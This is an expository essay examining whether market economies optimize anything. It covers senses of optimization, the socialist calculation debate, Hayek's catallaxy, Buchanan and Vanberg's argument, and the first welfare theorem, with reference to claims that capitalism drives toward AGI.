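# Do Markets Optimize Anything? Economic Theory and the Claim That Capitalism Drives Toward AGI

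## What would it mean for an economy to optimize something?

In a market economy, households and firms decide for themselves what to make, buy and sell, and mainly prices, rather than a central plan, coordinate their decisions. Economists have argued for about a century over whether this arrangement makes the best use of a society's labour, land and machines, and over what "best" would mean. More recently, some writers on technology have taken up the bolder idea that the market is a kind of intelligence, moving of its own accord towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

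The philosopher Nick Land (2014) told a conference that the question in the title *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* had guided twenty years of work. "Teleological" means "concerning ends or purposes", so the title suggests that capitalism and AI share an end. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". The economists Buchanan and Vanberg (1991) had already taken the opposite view in *The Market as a Creative Process*, writing that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything" (quoted in DBx 2022, *Quotation of the Day*).

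It is hard to say who is right because "optimize" covers several different claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Basic terms

Koopmans (1975) begins his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, with a familiar description of economics as the study of the "best use of scarce resources" and remarks that each noun and adjective in that phrase needs further definition. An optimization problem needs both a constraint and an objective function. "Scarce" implies a constraint, which limits the available outcomes. "Best" requires an objective function, which scores outcomes so that the best one is the one with the highest score.

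A baker has ten kilos of flour. Each kilo makes either one loaf, which earns £1 in profit and feeds four people, or one cake, which earns £3 and feeds two. If the objective function is profit, the best plan is ten cakes, for £30. If it is the number of people fed, the best plan is ten loaves, for forty people. The optimal plan depends on the objective function, which the flour does not determine.

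A market contains many bakers and customers, each with their own objective. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which supply equals demand and everyone does the best they can given those prices. Each participant has then solved their own optimization problem, but the definition leaves open whether the market as a whole has also solved a larger one.

Economists usually judge an economy as a whole by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This condition rules out waste but does not rank the outcomes that remain. If ten people all like cake, every division of a cake that wastes none of it is Pareto efficient, even one that gives the whole cake to one person.

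### Three senses of "optimize"

Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, writes that the terminology around optimization "has not yet settled down". Three meanings matter here. In as-if maximization, an outcome is the solution to some maximization problem, whether or not anything tried to solve it. A directional process reliably increases some quantity under stated conditions. A goal-directed system adjusts to disturbances so that it still reaches the same target.

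These kinds of optimization differ in how an economy would respond if a government tried to stop it from producing some technology. If the technology is only part of an as-if maximum, a new law changes the constraints, and the solution changes with them. If a directional process is at work, removing the conditions that sustain it should end the push toward the technology. A goal-directed system would be harder to stop, because it will reach the same result by another route.

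A soap film on a bent wire loop is a clear example of as-if maximization. The film settles into a shape with less area than any nearby shape, and a mathematician could find that shape by solving a minimization problem (which is a maximization problem with the sign reversed). The film does no such calculation, because surface tension simply pulls on every patch until the pulls balance. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, gives similar examples from physics. A falling apple follows the path that minimizes a certain integral over the time of its fall, and light bouncing off a mirror takes the quickest route. Samuelson adds that nobody will be tempted to credit the apple with deliberate choice. Physicists use such descriptions because one principle can cover several cases. The quickest-route principle, for example, also applies to light entering water, while the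 equal-angles rule applies only to reflection.

A river is a directional process, although it looks more purposeful because its water flows around a boulder in its way. Water runs downhill from wherever it is, and this local rule accounts for everything a river does, including failing to reach the ocean. The Jordan, for example, ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level. Someone who assumed that rivers were trying to reach the ocean would be right about most large rivers but wrong about the Jordan, whose course the downhill rule does predict. Anyone who mistakes a river for a goal-directed system will therefore overestimate what it can get past.

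The AI safety researcher Alex Flint would place these cases on a single scale. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it if only gravity were acting. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Flint treats the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree. That seems correct, but for predicting what happens after an intervention, it is useful to divide the scale between systems that can get past such a barrier and systems that cannot.

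A thermostat only just counts as goal-directed. If someone opens a window, the boiler burns for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees. If someone turns the dial to 17, the same mechanism holds the room at 17. Flint calls this property retargetability, and balls in valleys lack it. But the thermostat can heat the room only through the boiler, so if the boiler breaks, the room gets cold. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal, which seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. These cases have food in common, but no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. One simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so talk of a goal adds little.

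A chess program is a much fuller example of optimization. If its opponent blocks one attack, it starts another. An opponent who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Programmers chose its narrow goal, but within the game it keeps pursuing that goal as its methods change.

Natural selection is the hardest of these to classify. It is directional, because heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. It can also look inventive. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic may evolve pumps that expel the drug, enzymes that destroy it, or altered molecules to which it no longer binds. Selection has even produced animals that pursue goals with great ingenuity. But selection itself has no goal and no foresight. It generally won't take a large population through a long series of harmful steps to reach something better. It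 also doesn't reliably increase anything except relative reproductive success. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall because their neighbours do, and all of them put wood into trunks they wouldn't need if they all stayed short.

A system can have goal-directed parts, or make goal-directed products, without being goal-directed itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit are similarly cautious about human groups. They accept that some groups are agents in their own right. A company can qualify because its procedures turn its members' views into reasonably coherent decisions, which the company then acts on. But they treat talk of what "the market" demands as shorthand for a pattern in what many individuals believe and do.

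That is a good reason to doubt claims that markets have purposes, but it does not settle the matter. Flint gives the example of a tree, which has no central mind and no part that optimizes for the rest, yet will often grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. A system can therefore tend robustly towards a target with no one in charge. To judge whether an economy does this, we also have to look at how it responds when disturbed.

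### The triviality problem

There is a cheap way to show that an economy maximizes something. Take everything it produced last year, down to the last nail, and call that outcome $x^*$. Now define a function:

$$W(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=x^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Whatever an economy does, we can afterwards choose a function $W$ that its behaviour maximizes. We could do this even if the economy had produced a famine. Because such a function exists for any behaviour, its existence is not evidence of anything.

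This problem also arises in the philosophy of mind. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the "intentional stance", a strategy in which an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably and voluminously predicts really is a believer. That would seem to include a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, the strategy correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that the strategy adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

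Economists met the same difficulty in their theory of the consumer. Samuelson recalls that before the mid-1930s utility theory was sinking towards "a sterile tautology". Its defenders said that people maximize their satisfaction. When asked what satisfaction was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Once the redundant term is removed, the claim is only that people do what they do. Buchanan still had this worry decades later. In his comment in Liberty Fund's *James Buchanan on "process" and the market order (1982)*, he argues that an observer can look back on a series of choices and describe "as if" functions that they maximize, but that the choosing itself generates those functions.

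A quantity can be well defined and still be useless. *Real Patterns* describes Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock Dennett has ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity exists, but unlike a centre of gravity, it doesn't help anyone predict anything.

Samuelson's solution was to look for observations that maximization would rule out. Suppose that on Monday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper spends £9 on four apples and one pear, when one apple and four pears would have cost only £6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £9 on one apple and four pears, when Monday's basket would have cost only £6. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both choices. The hypothesis that shoppers maximize therefore has content, because choices like these would contradict it.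 A defender can still rescue it by saying that the shopper's tastes changed overnight, but each such rescue reduces the range of behaviour the theory rules out.

The hypothesis has a less obvious consequence for firms. Samuelson considers a firm that maximizes profit and buys ninety-nine inputs. If a rise in the price of fertilizer makes it buy more caviar, then a rise in the price of caviar must make it buy more fertilizer. Someone who had observed only the first response could therefore predict the second, which they could not do by merely redescribing the firm's past purchases.

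Computer scientists have since turned the predictive test into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given objective function $U$. For a single decision $D$ among $n$ options, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(D\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

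Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $s$ is what it observes. The candidate models $\pi'$ cover every level of competence at $U$, and each is as random as that level permits. The final term subtracts what blind guessing would score. In the paper's running example, a mouse can step towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system measured against a quantity it cannot affect.

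MacDermott and colleagues also address functions that merely reward whatever the system did. They have the function score consequences in the world and not the system's own actions. This only partly solves the problem, because if every action leaves a distinct trace, an observer can fit a function to the traces just as closely. The remaining protection is to specify the function before observing what the system does.

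Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They note that the mouse's run through the maze fits wanting this cheese, any cheese, or just an end to hunger. They also replace the mouse with a stone, whose random and optimal behaviour are the same because it cannot move. They conclude that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

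Experiments can settle part of this worry. Swapping the cheese for bread, or feeding the mouse first, would show which description still fits the mouse's behavior. Dennett replies to the rest that the choice to adopt the intentional stance is free, but the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective". Another of their objections is more damaging for economies. The measure assumes one decision-maker whose payoff does not depend on what others decide. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An economy has millions of interacting decision-makers, so nobody is going to compute this score for one, and the remaining tests are cruder.

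### Three tests for an economy

The naming test is whether anyone specified the quantity in advance. The claim that the economy maximizes output can turn out false if someone has specified the measure and the period. No evidence could disprove the claim that the economy maximizes whatever it has been moving towards, or a claim that switches from output to profit to "intelligence" as the evidence requires.

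The stability test is whether an economy keeps optimizing the same quantity when ownership or tastes change. Imagine a country where one duke owns all the land and spends the rents on racehorses. A reform divides the land among ten thousand farmers, who spend the rents on shoes, and workshops replace stables. The claim that the economy was maximizing racehorses would have described only what the duke wanted. A quantity that the economy itself optimizes would be the same before and after the reform, just as checkmate remains the target of a chess program whoever owns the computer. A scoring rule that has to change every time wealth changes hands reflects the preferences of whoever holds the wealth.

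The obstacle test is whether a system finds new means when something blocks the old ones. People and firms constantly pass it in pursuit of their own goals, which can be mistaken for the economy passing it. When a storm closes a harbour, for example, shippers send their cargo through another because each of them loses money on every idle day. This is good evidence that shippers have goals. If the whole economy had a goal, the economy-wide quantity it optimizes would also tend to recover where no individual or firm gains by restoring it. In an overworked fishery, the crews can pass the test while the fishery as a whole fails it. If one kind of net is banned, every crew finds another way to fill its boat, but the total catch keeps falling.

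## What did the socialist calculation debate show about markets?

In 1920 economists began to argue about whether a government that owned every factory, mine and farm could use them sensibly. To decide whether planners could replace markets, both sides had to say what markets do. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who defended planning, came to think of the market as an old-fashioned computer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that mathematical descriptions of an economy leave out the main thing markets do, which is to use knowledge that no single person has.

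### Mises on production without prices

The debate began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a socialist government would have no way to compare costs. He thought it could still find exchange rates for consumer goods. People would get coupons for them and swap what they did not want, and if one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials could use that rate. But the state would own all the machines, raw materials and half-finished goods, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

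Suppose a government is considering a new railway. The line would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machines. A private company can compare the savings and costs in money and build the line if the savings are larger. Officials without prices would have one list of tons and hours saved and another of tons and hours spent, but no common unit for comparing them. They could still order the railway, but only on a vague estimate. Mises grants that a government can decide what it wants without calculation, for example by preferring 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but he argues that it needs calculation to find the cheapest way to produce the wine.

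Some socialists proposed to count hours of labour instead. Mises answers with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, while the second needs nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. The two products have the same value in the labour accounts, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

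Mises also considered letting a state coal syndicate sell coal to a state iron syndicate. He said that no price could form unless each syndicate owned its own plant, in which case the arrangement would no longer be socialism. He asserted this more than he argued for it, and Lange later attacked this claim.

Mises accepted that prices leave out some things worth having. A company planning a waterworks can count the tourists it will drive away from a waterfall, but not the waterfall's beauty. He also allowed that a socialist economy could carry on with its old prices if nothing ever changed, but he thought it could not adjust sensibly to change. In his account of markets, each owner calculates for their own business, and nobody needs to calculate for the economy as a whole.

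### Lange's planning board

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936 and 1937), Lange replied that a planning board could find the right prices without private ownership. He suggested that the future board put up a statue of Mises for forcing socialists to take the problem seriously.

Lange's case built on earlier work by the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, who had written the conditions for equilibrium in a socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations. The planners need the prices that satisfy all the equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange answered that the board could find the prices by trial and error, without solving the equations on paper.

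Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, describes the procedure, which the economist Abba Lerner also helped to develop. Here is how it might go for steel:

1. The board posts a price of 30 roubles a ton, which may be no more than a guess.
2. The manager of the state steelworks has orders to expand output until the last ton costs as much to make as it sells for. If the first ton costs 1 rouble, the second 2 roubles and so on, the steelworks makes 30 tons.
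3. Managers of other factories work out how much steel they want at 30 roubles, and together they order 60 tons.
4. The board sees that orders exceed output by 30 tons, so it raises the price to 45 roubles.

In the next round the steelworks makes 45 tons, but the other factories order only 30, so the board lowers the price. At 40 roubles the steelworks makes 40 tons and the factories order 40, so the board leaves the price alone.

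The board only had to notice shortages and surpluses, without learning the steelworks' costs or the factories' plans. But it had to correct the prices of every good at once, and a new price for steel would change how much coal and how many lorries people ordered, so each correction would disturb the others. Lange later admitted he had assumed "without question" that the prices would settle down.

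The managers in this scheme follow rules set by the board instead of trying to make a profit. Langbert, a critic of the scheme, quotes the passage in which Lange makes this substitution. If the managers follow the rules perfectly, prices and outputs are the same as in a competitive market of profit-seekers. So an observer who saw only the equilibrium could not tell what anyone was trying to do.

The observer also could not tell whose preferences the economy was serving. Feiwel (1978) explains that a price, in the widest sense, is the terms on which one alternative can replace another. Anyone who knows a set of preferences and the available methods of production can work out those terms, even without a market. The preferences may belong to consumers, planners or a mixture of the two.

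Hayek's reply to Lange in 1940 was mostly practical. As Jacek Kochanowicz summarizes it in the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek asked what would make managers obey the rules, and how inspectors could check that a manager had picked the cheapest method without working out the cost of every alternative. Other critics saw Lange's scheme as a surrender. Huerta de Soto (2014), in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*, quotes the retort that socialists were now "busy designing schemes" that kept market prices and competition. The criticism has some merit, but if a board could imitate the market successfully, Mises would be wrong that private ownership is essential for finding prices.

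Soviet history is a poor test of the idea. Yuri Maltsev, in a foreword to the same edition, writes that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates, and that widespread shortages followed. But Soviet officials did not keep raising prices until the shortages ended, as Lange's board would have done. Langbert thinks no bureaucracy could move prices that flexibly, which may be right but is a claim about bureaucracies, not the equations.

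### Could a computer draw up the plan?

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that technology had made the dispute obsolete. Planners could put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He described the market as a computing device from before electronics, with each round of price changes as one step in the calculation. In his view it was slow, it overshot, and each price change made somebody poorer. He still saw some use for it, because a computer has limited capacity and some economic processes might involve too many goods for one to handle.

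The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how much capacity a planner would need. The estimate uses linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for problems in industrial planning. A linear programme has the form

$$\max_{y}\; v\cdot y \quad\text{subject to}\quad Cy\le x$$

Here $y$ lists how much of each good to make, $v$ lists the value of one unit of each good, $x$ lists the available resources, and $C$ records how much of each resource every good uses up. The solution also gives a "shadow price" for each resource, which is how much one more unit of it would raise the total. The baker with ten kilos of flour was solving a small linear programme. The shadow price of a kilo of flour is £3 if the aim is profit, because it would make one more cake, and four people fed if the aim is to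 feed people. The planners therefore cannot compute any shadow prices until someone chooses $v$.

For the best methods that Shalizi knew of, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^{2}\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities to choose, $m$ is the number of constraints and $\epsilon$ is the error that the planners will accept. If $m$ and $n$ grow together, the work grows as $n^{3.5}$. A problem with a thousand times as many quantities then takes about 30 billion times as long.

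The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, good commercial software could handle that many quantities in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan must also account for location. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and computing a single plan would then take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

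The obvious shortcuts do not help much. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time because the work depends on the logarithm of the error, so allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to managers is as hard as computing the whole plan, at least by any method Shalizi knew of. Dividing the economy into independent parts would save a great deal of time, but nearly every industry draws on the same supply of labour, so the parts would not be independent.

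The thousand-year figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. If someone found a method whose work grew as $n^{2.5}$, the same plan would take about one year. A large data centre today also does far more than a thousand times as much arithmetic as a desktop machine from 2012, although dividing this kind of problem among many processors is difficult. But a real plan would need more than a thousand locations, and it would have to cover different dates and deal with fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and costs like that violate the assumptions behind the formula. No general-purpose method solves such problems efficiently. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) writes that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle".

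Some readers of the first essay objected that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be feasible. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts from a list of outputs that the planners want, without addressing how they chose them, and works backwards to the resources those outputs require. If each good uses only a few direct inputs, planning for a thousand times as many goods takes about a thousand times as long, rather than 30 billion times as long.

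Shalizi answers that this only adds up the resources needed for an existing plan. It assumes that the planners have already decided what to make and chosen a single way to make each thing. But a builder can often use either steel or concrete, and which is cheaper depends on the relative value of steel and cement. Mises made this point about the railway. Planners would have to repeat the calculation a great many times to compare all the alternatives.

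Better algorithms and more capable AI may well shrink the computation, perhaps by finding good plans that aren't guaranteed to be the best. Planners would still need to choose $v$. A firm can use profit, but planners for a whole country cannot, because they set the prices used to calculate it. Shalizi adds that money is a claim on other people's goods, so it makes no sense for an economy as a whole to maximize its claims on itself. Kantorovich avoided the problem by assuming a fixed assortment, such as three nappies for every towel, and producing as much as possible in that ratio, but somebody has to choose the ratio. No one has real preferences about 12 billion quantities, and if citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials will fill in the rest according to their own values.

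A market doesn't need anyone to write down $v$, but what people can spend still determines which wants count. In a famine, someone with no money adds nothing to the demand for bread. Redistributing wealth would change the implicit weights, as it did when shoes replaced the duke's racehorses.

Shalizi doesn't object to planning itself, and quotes a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon. A visitor from Mars has a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the view would be green, because most people work inside organizations. Managers can plan inside a firm because the pursuit of money gives them a clear, narrow objective function.

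### Knowledge that no planner has

All these calculations take $C$, $x$ and $v$ as known. Hayek thought this assumes away the real problem, because the facts that matter to production are scattered among millions of people, and many are local and short-lived. One person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half-empty. Statisticians can't pass this knowledge on to a central office, because their statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details.

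Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a mine closes or an inventor finds a new use for the metal, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer of cans then uses less tin, or switches to a substitute, without knowing which event happened. The makers of the substitute see their orders rise and adjust too. Many thousands of people end up saving tin, although perhaps only a handful know why it became scarcer.

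The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued that planners could do without markets in machines and materials, because by valuing finished goods, consumers also value whatever goes into making them. Hayek replied that only someone who also knew all the conditions of supply could work out the value of the inputs from the value of the goods, and that no one knows all those conditions.

This objection is more damaging to Lange's computer than to his board, because the computer needs all the data in one place. The board leaves local facts with its managers and learns about them only through shortages and surpluses. But it still needs a list of goods before it can post prices, and each entry on that list groups different things together.

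In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argues that people discover through competition which things are goods at all, and how scarce or valuable they are. A planning board in 1990 could not have set a price for smartphones, which did not yet exist. Hayek compares competition to a sporting event or an examination, which nobody would bother to hold if they already knew the result.

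Nobody can measure how close competition comes to the best possible result, because that would require knowing everything competition might have discovered, and competition would then be unnecessary. Hayek accepts that this makes the theory of competition impossible to verify in exactly the cases where it is interesting. The only available test is to compare societies that rely on competition with societies that suppress it, and Hayek thinks history provides strong evidence in favor of competition.

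Hayek calls this judging the market "from the bottom up", against the available alternatives, rather than from the top down, against an ideal. This is a reasonable way to choose between institutions, but admirers of markets often overlook that if the optimum is unknown, they can't justifiably claim that markets find it. Anyone comparing societies also has to choose a measure, such as income or life expectancy.

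### Is the market a computer?

People who call the market a computer are closer to Lange than to Hayek. A computer needs a problem and some data before it can start. Lange's market has both, and its rounds of price changes solve equations that already exist, whereas in Hayek's account firms and traders are still finding out what the data are.

The contrast is weaker in Hayek's earlier work. In 1945 he wrote that the price system brings about a solution that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached, which is nearly Lange's view. But he compared prices to a telecommunications system, which carries messages and does not solve equations. By 1968 Hayek had dropped the idea of a ready-made problem.

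Even Lange's comparison does not give the market an objective function. The equation $x + 2 = 5$ has the solution 3, but solving it does not show that 3 is optimal. Showing that the prices at which supply equals demand are also optimal in some sense requires a separate proof with its own assumptions.

Lange also called the market a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own errors, as a thermostat does. The market corrects the gap between supply and demand. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises until the gap is gone, but people still use less tin than before. The market does not restore the earlier level of use the way a thermostat restores a set temperature. The gap closes because individual sellers gain by raising their prices, so we need not suppose that the market as a whole has a goal.

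### Catallaxy and economy

Hayek thought the word "economy" was misleading. In the strict sense, an economy is an arrangement in which someone uses means to serve a single ranked set of ends. A household is an economy, since parents with £50 left at the end of the month can decide that shoes come before a trip to the cinema. In a passage from *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), reproduced by DBx, Hayek gives farms and enterprises as further examples and describes a national economy as a network of such economies. He calls this network a "catallaxy" when a market connects its parts.

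A catallaxy does not ensure that the ends most people think important come first. For example, a rich person's dog may have an operation before a poor child gets glasses. Hayek acknowledges this and says it is one of the main reasons people rebel against the market. In his view, socialists want to turn the catallaxy into a true economy, with one scale of values for everyone. Everyone would then have to serve that scale, and the organizers could draw only on what they themselves knew.

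In another passage from the same book, which the blog Cafe Hayek reproduces, Hayek writes that "in the last resort" there are no economic ends. People work, trade and save for health, music, comfort or their children, and economic activity determines how much of their limited means goes to each purpose. Hayek elsewhere compares the price system to language. People use English to write both love letters and tax returns, and it is not for either in particular.

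Hayek still speaks of a "maximum", in quotation marks. Competition tends to leave each good in the hands of whoever can make it at least as cheaply as anyone else, so the economy gets somewhere near the limit of what people know how to produce. But many different combinations of goods lie on that limit, and which one people get depends on unforeseeable circumstances. Hayek compares this to a game of skill and luck whose rules make the total winnings large without fixing anyone's share. The market therefore behaves roughly as if it were maximizing something, although it has no goal.

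The argument from catallaxy shows only that nobody consciously ranks the ends of a whole market order. A tree doesn't consciously rank ends either, but it still tends towards a target when it grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Hayek's definition of an economy therefore cannot by itself rule out a market that tends towards something nobody chose.

### Buchanan and Vanberg's argument

The American economist James Buchanan and the German economist Viktor Vanberg offered a more direct argument for the claim that a market economy as a whole maximizes nothing. Buchanan and Vanberg (2002), in *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism*, restate it at length. Its steps are roughly these:

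1. To say that an economy maximizes value, one needs a measure of value that does not depend on what people in that economy go on to choose.
2. The standard economic model provides such a measure by holding fixed people's preferences, their resources and the technologies they know. Together these determine the most value that the economy could yield.
3. Some choices are creative. They change the preferences, resources or technologies, where an ordinary choice only reacts to them.
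4. Nobody can allow for creative choices in advance, because nobody knows today what people will first think of tomorrow.
5. So, as long as people are free to make creative choices, there is no fixed maximum for the market to reach.

The shipping container is a good example. In 1955, an economist with enough data could in principle have worked out the most valuable use of London's docks, given the ships, cranes and dockers of the time. In 1956, the American haulier Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker to sea with 58 containers on board. As container ships spread, most of London's old docks lost their trade, and the 1955 calculation became irrelevant. McLean and others had changed what was possible, so the market had not moved closer to the 1955 maximum.

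One could still insist that people maximize whatever they choose, but Buchanan and Vanberg dismiss that claim as empty.

Buchanan and Vanberg's conclusion is stronger than Hayek's. Hayek's point about discovery is compatible with an economy that has a best allocation, even if no one can find it, just as a chess position may have a best move that no player can find. For Buchanan and Vanberg, the economy is more like a game in which the players keep adding squares and pieces, so "the best move" never has a fixed meaning. *Economics for a creative world* makes the related argument, in terms borrowed from physics, that novelty is incompatible with a stable space of possibilities.

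Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, went further and argued that even an omniscient designer could not reproduce the results of a market, because people do not know what they will choose until they are trading. This version depends on a contested view of free will, as Buchanan more or less acknowledges. The container example does not depend on that view, since it requires only that no one in 1955 could have included the container trade in the sum.

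The argument is much stronger over decades than over minutes. In several regions of the United States, the operator of the electricity grid collects offers from power stations, and every five minutes a computer looks for the cheapest combination that will meet demand. This market has an explicit objective function, and the calculation produces shadow prices that the operator uses as real ones. The argument is weaker here because nobody invents a new kind of power station in five minutes. Buchanan and Vanberg themselves accept that many people in a market only react to changes, and that an economist can predict those reactions within limits.

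The argument is also limited to value, so it doesn't show that a market maximizes or minimizes nothing at all. Creative choices could rule out any fixed maximum of value and still tend to increase something else, such as the number of different products or the amount of energy people use. The market would then be a directional process. Deciding whether it is one, and for which quantity, requires evidence about how firms compete and invest.

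Buchanan and Vanberg propose to judge the market's rules, rather than its outcomes, by the interests of the people who live under them. This brings purposes back into the assessment, but they are the citizens' purposes. For instance, a government can cap total emissions of a pollutant and let firms trade permits, which keeps emissions within the limit even if none of the traders cares about it.

### Harmful discoveries and larger populations

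Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure, but Witt (2013) objects in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that it may lead to discoveries people would have been better off without. Firms compete through innovations as well as prices, and nobody can predict all the consequences of an innovation, so rapid discovery does not by itself prove that the public benefits. For example, in 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The additive was cheap and very profitable, but it put lead into children's blood for decades.

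Witt concludes that the argument from knowledge can't justify an absolute rejection of redistribution or environmental policy. That seems right, and it weakens Hayek's claim that competition improves the prospects of a person picked at random, but not the claim that markets have no purpose. If anything, markets are harder to describe as aiming at human welfare when they find harmful products like leaded petrol as readily as beneficial ones like penicillin.

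Hayek's later work is harder to reconcile with the idea that the market order serves no particular end. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that the customs of property and trade spread because groups that followed them could support more people and so outgrew their neighbours. He counted these larger populations as an achievement of the market order. A reader might infer that markets had been maximizing population all along.

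But this is a claim about selection among customs, and selection can increase a quantity without any goal. It also depends on conditions that held for most of history, when more food meant that more children survived. Those conditions no longer hold in many rich market economies, where births have fallen well below the level needed to keep the population steady. Women in South Korea now have fewer than one child each on average. If the market were aiming at a larger population, something in it should push births back up, but companies respond to lower pushchair sales by looking for other products to sell.

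## What do the welfare theorems say a competitive market maximizes?

The two welfare theorems link competitive equilibrium to Pareto efficiency. Oskar Lange published an early version of the first in 1942, and Kenneth Arrow gave both their modern form in 1951. People who say markets are optimal usually have these theorems in mind.

### The first theorem

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It assumes that nobody is big enough to influence prices, that everything people care about has a market, and that nobody's well-being or output depends directly on what others consume or make. It also assumes that some small change in what a person consumes would always make them happier (local non-satiation).

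The proof takes only a few lines. *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, starts by assuming that the theorem is false. This means that an economy is in equilibrium, but some other feasible allocation would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who is better off in the new allocation must have a basket of goods that costs more than they had to spend. If they could have afforded it, they would have bought it.
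2. Anyone who is no worse off must have a basket that costs at least as much as they had to spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the change to get something slightly better.
3. Added together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone had to spend.
4. What people had to spend was the value of the goods they started with plus the profits of all the firms. The firms were already making as much profit as they could at these prices, so no other production plan would have been worth more.
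5. The new baskets are therefore worth more than everything the economy could have supplied, so the new allocation was not feasible after all.

In symbols, let $p$ be the equilibrium prices. Person $i$ starts with goods $\omega_i$ and would receive $x_i$ in the new allocation. Firm $j$ produces $y_j^*$ in equilibrium and would produce $y_j$ in the new allocation. Then

$$\sum_i p\cdot x_i \;>\; \sum_i p\cdot\omega_i+\sum_j p\cdot y_j^* \;\ge\; \sum_i p\cdot\omega_i+\sum_j p\cdot y_j$$

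But people cannot receive more goods than the economy has, so the left side cannot be larger than the right.

The proof does not require comparing one person's happiness with another's. It also assumes the economy is already in equilibrium, so it does not show whether trading would lead to equilibrium.

The theorem fails without non-satiation. In an example from the notes, A starts with two units of one good and B with two units of another. B wants both goods, while A is equally content with any basket. At equal prices, one equilibrium leaves each with one unit of each good. Giving everything to B would make B better off and leave A just as content.

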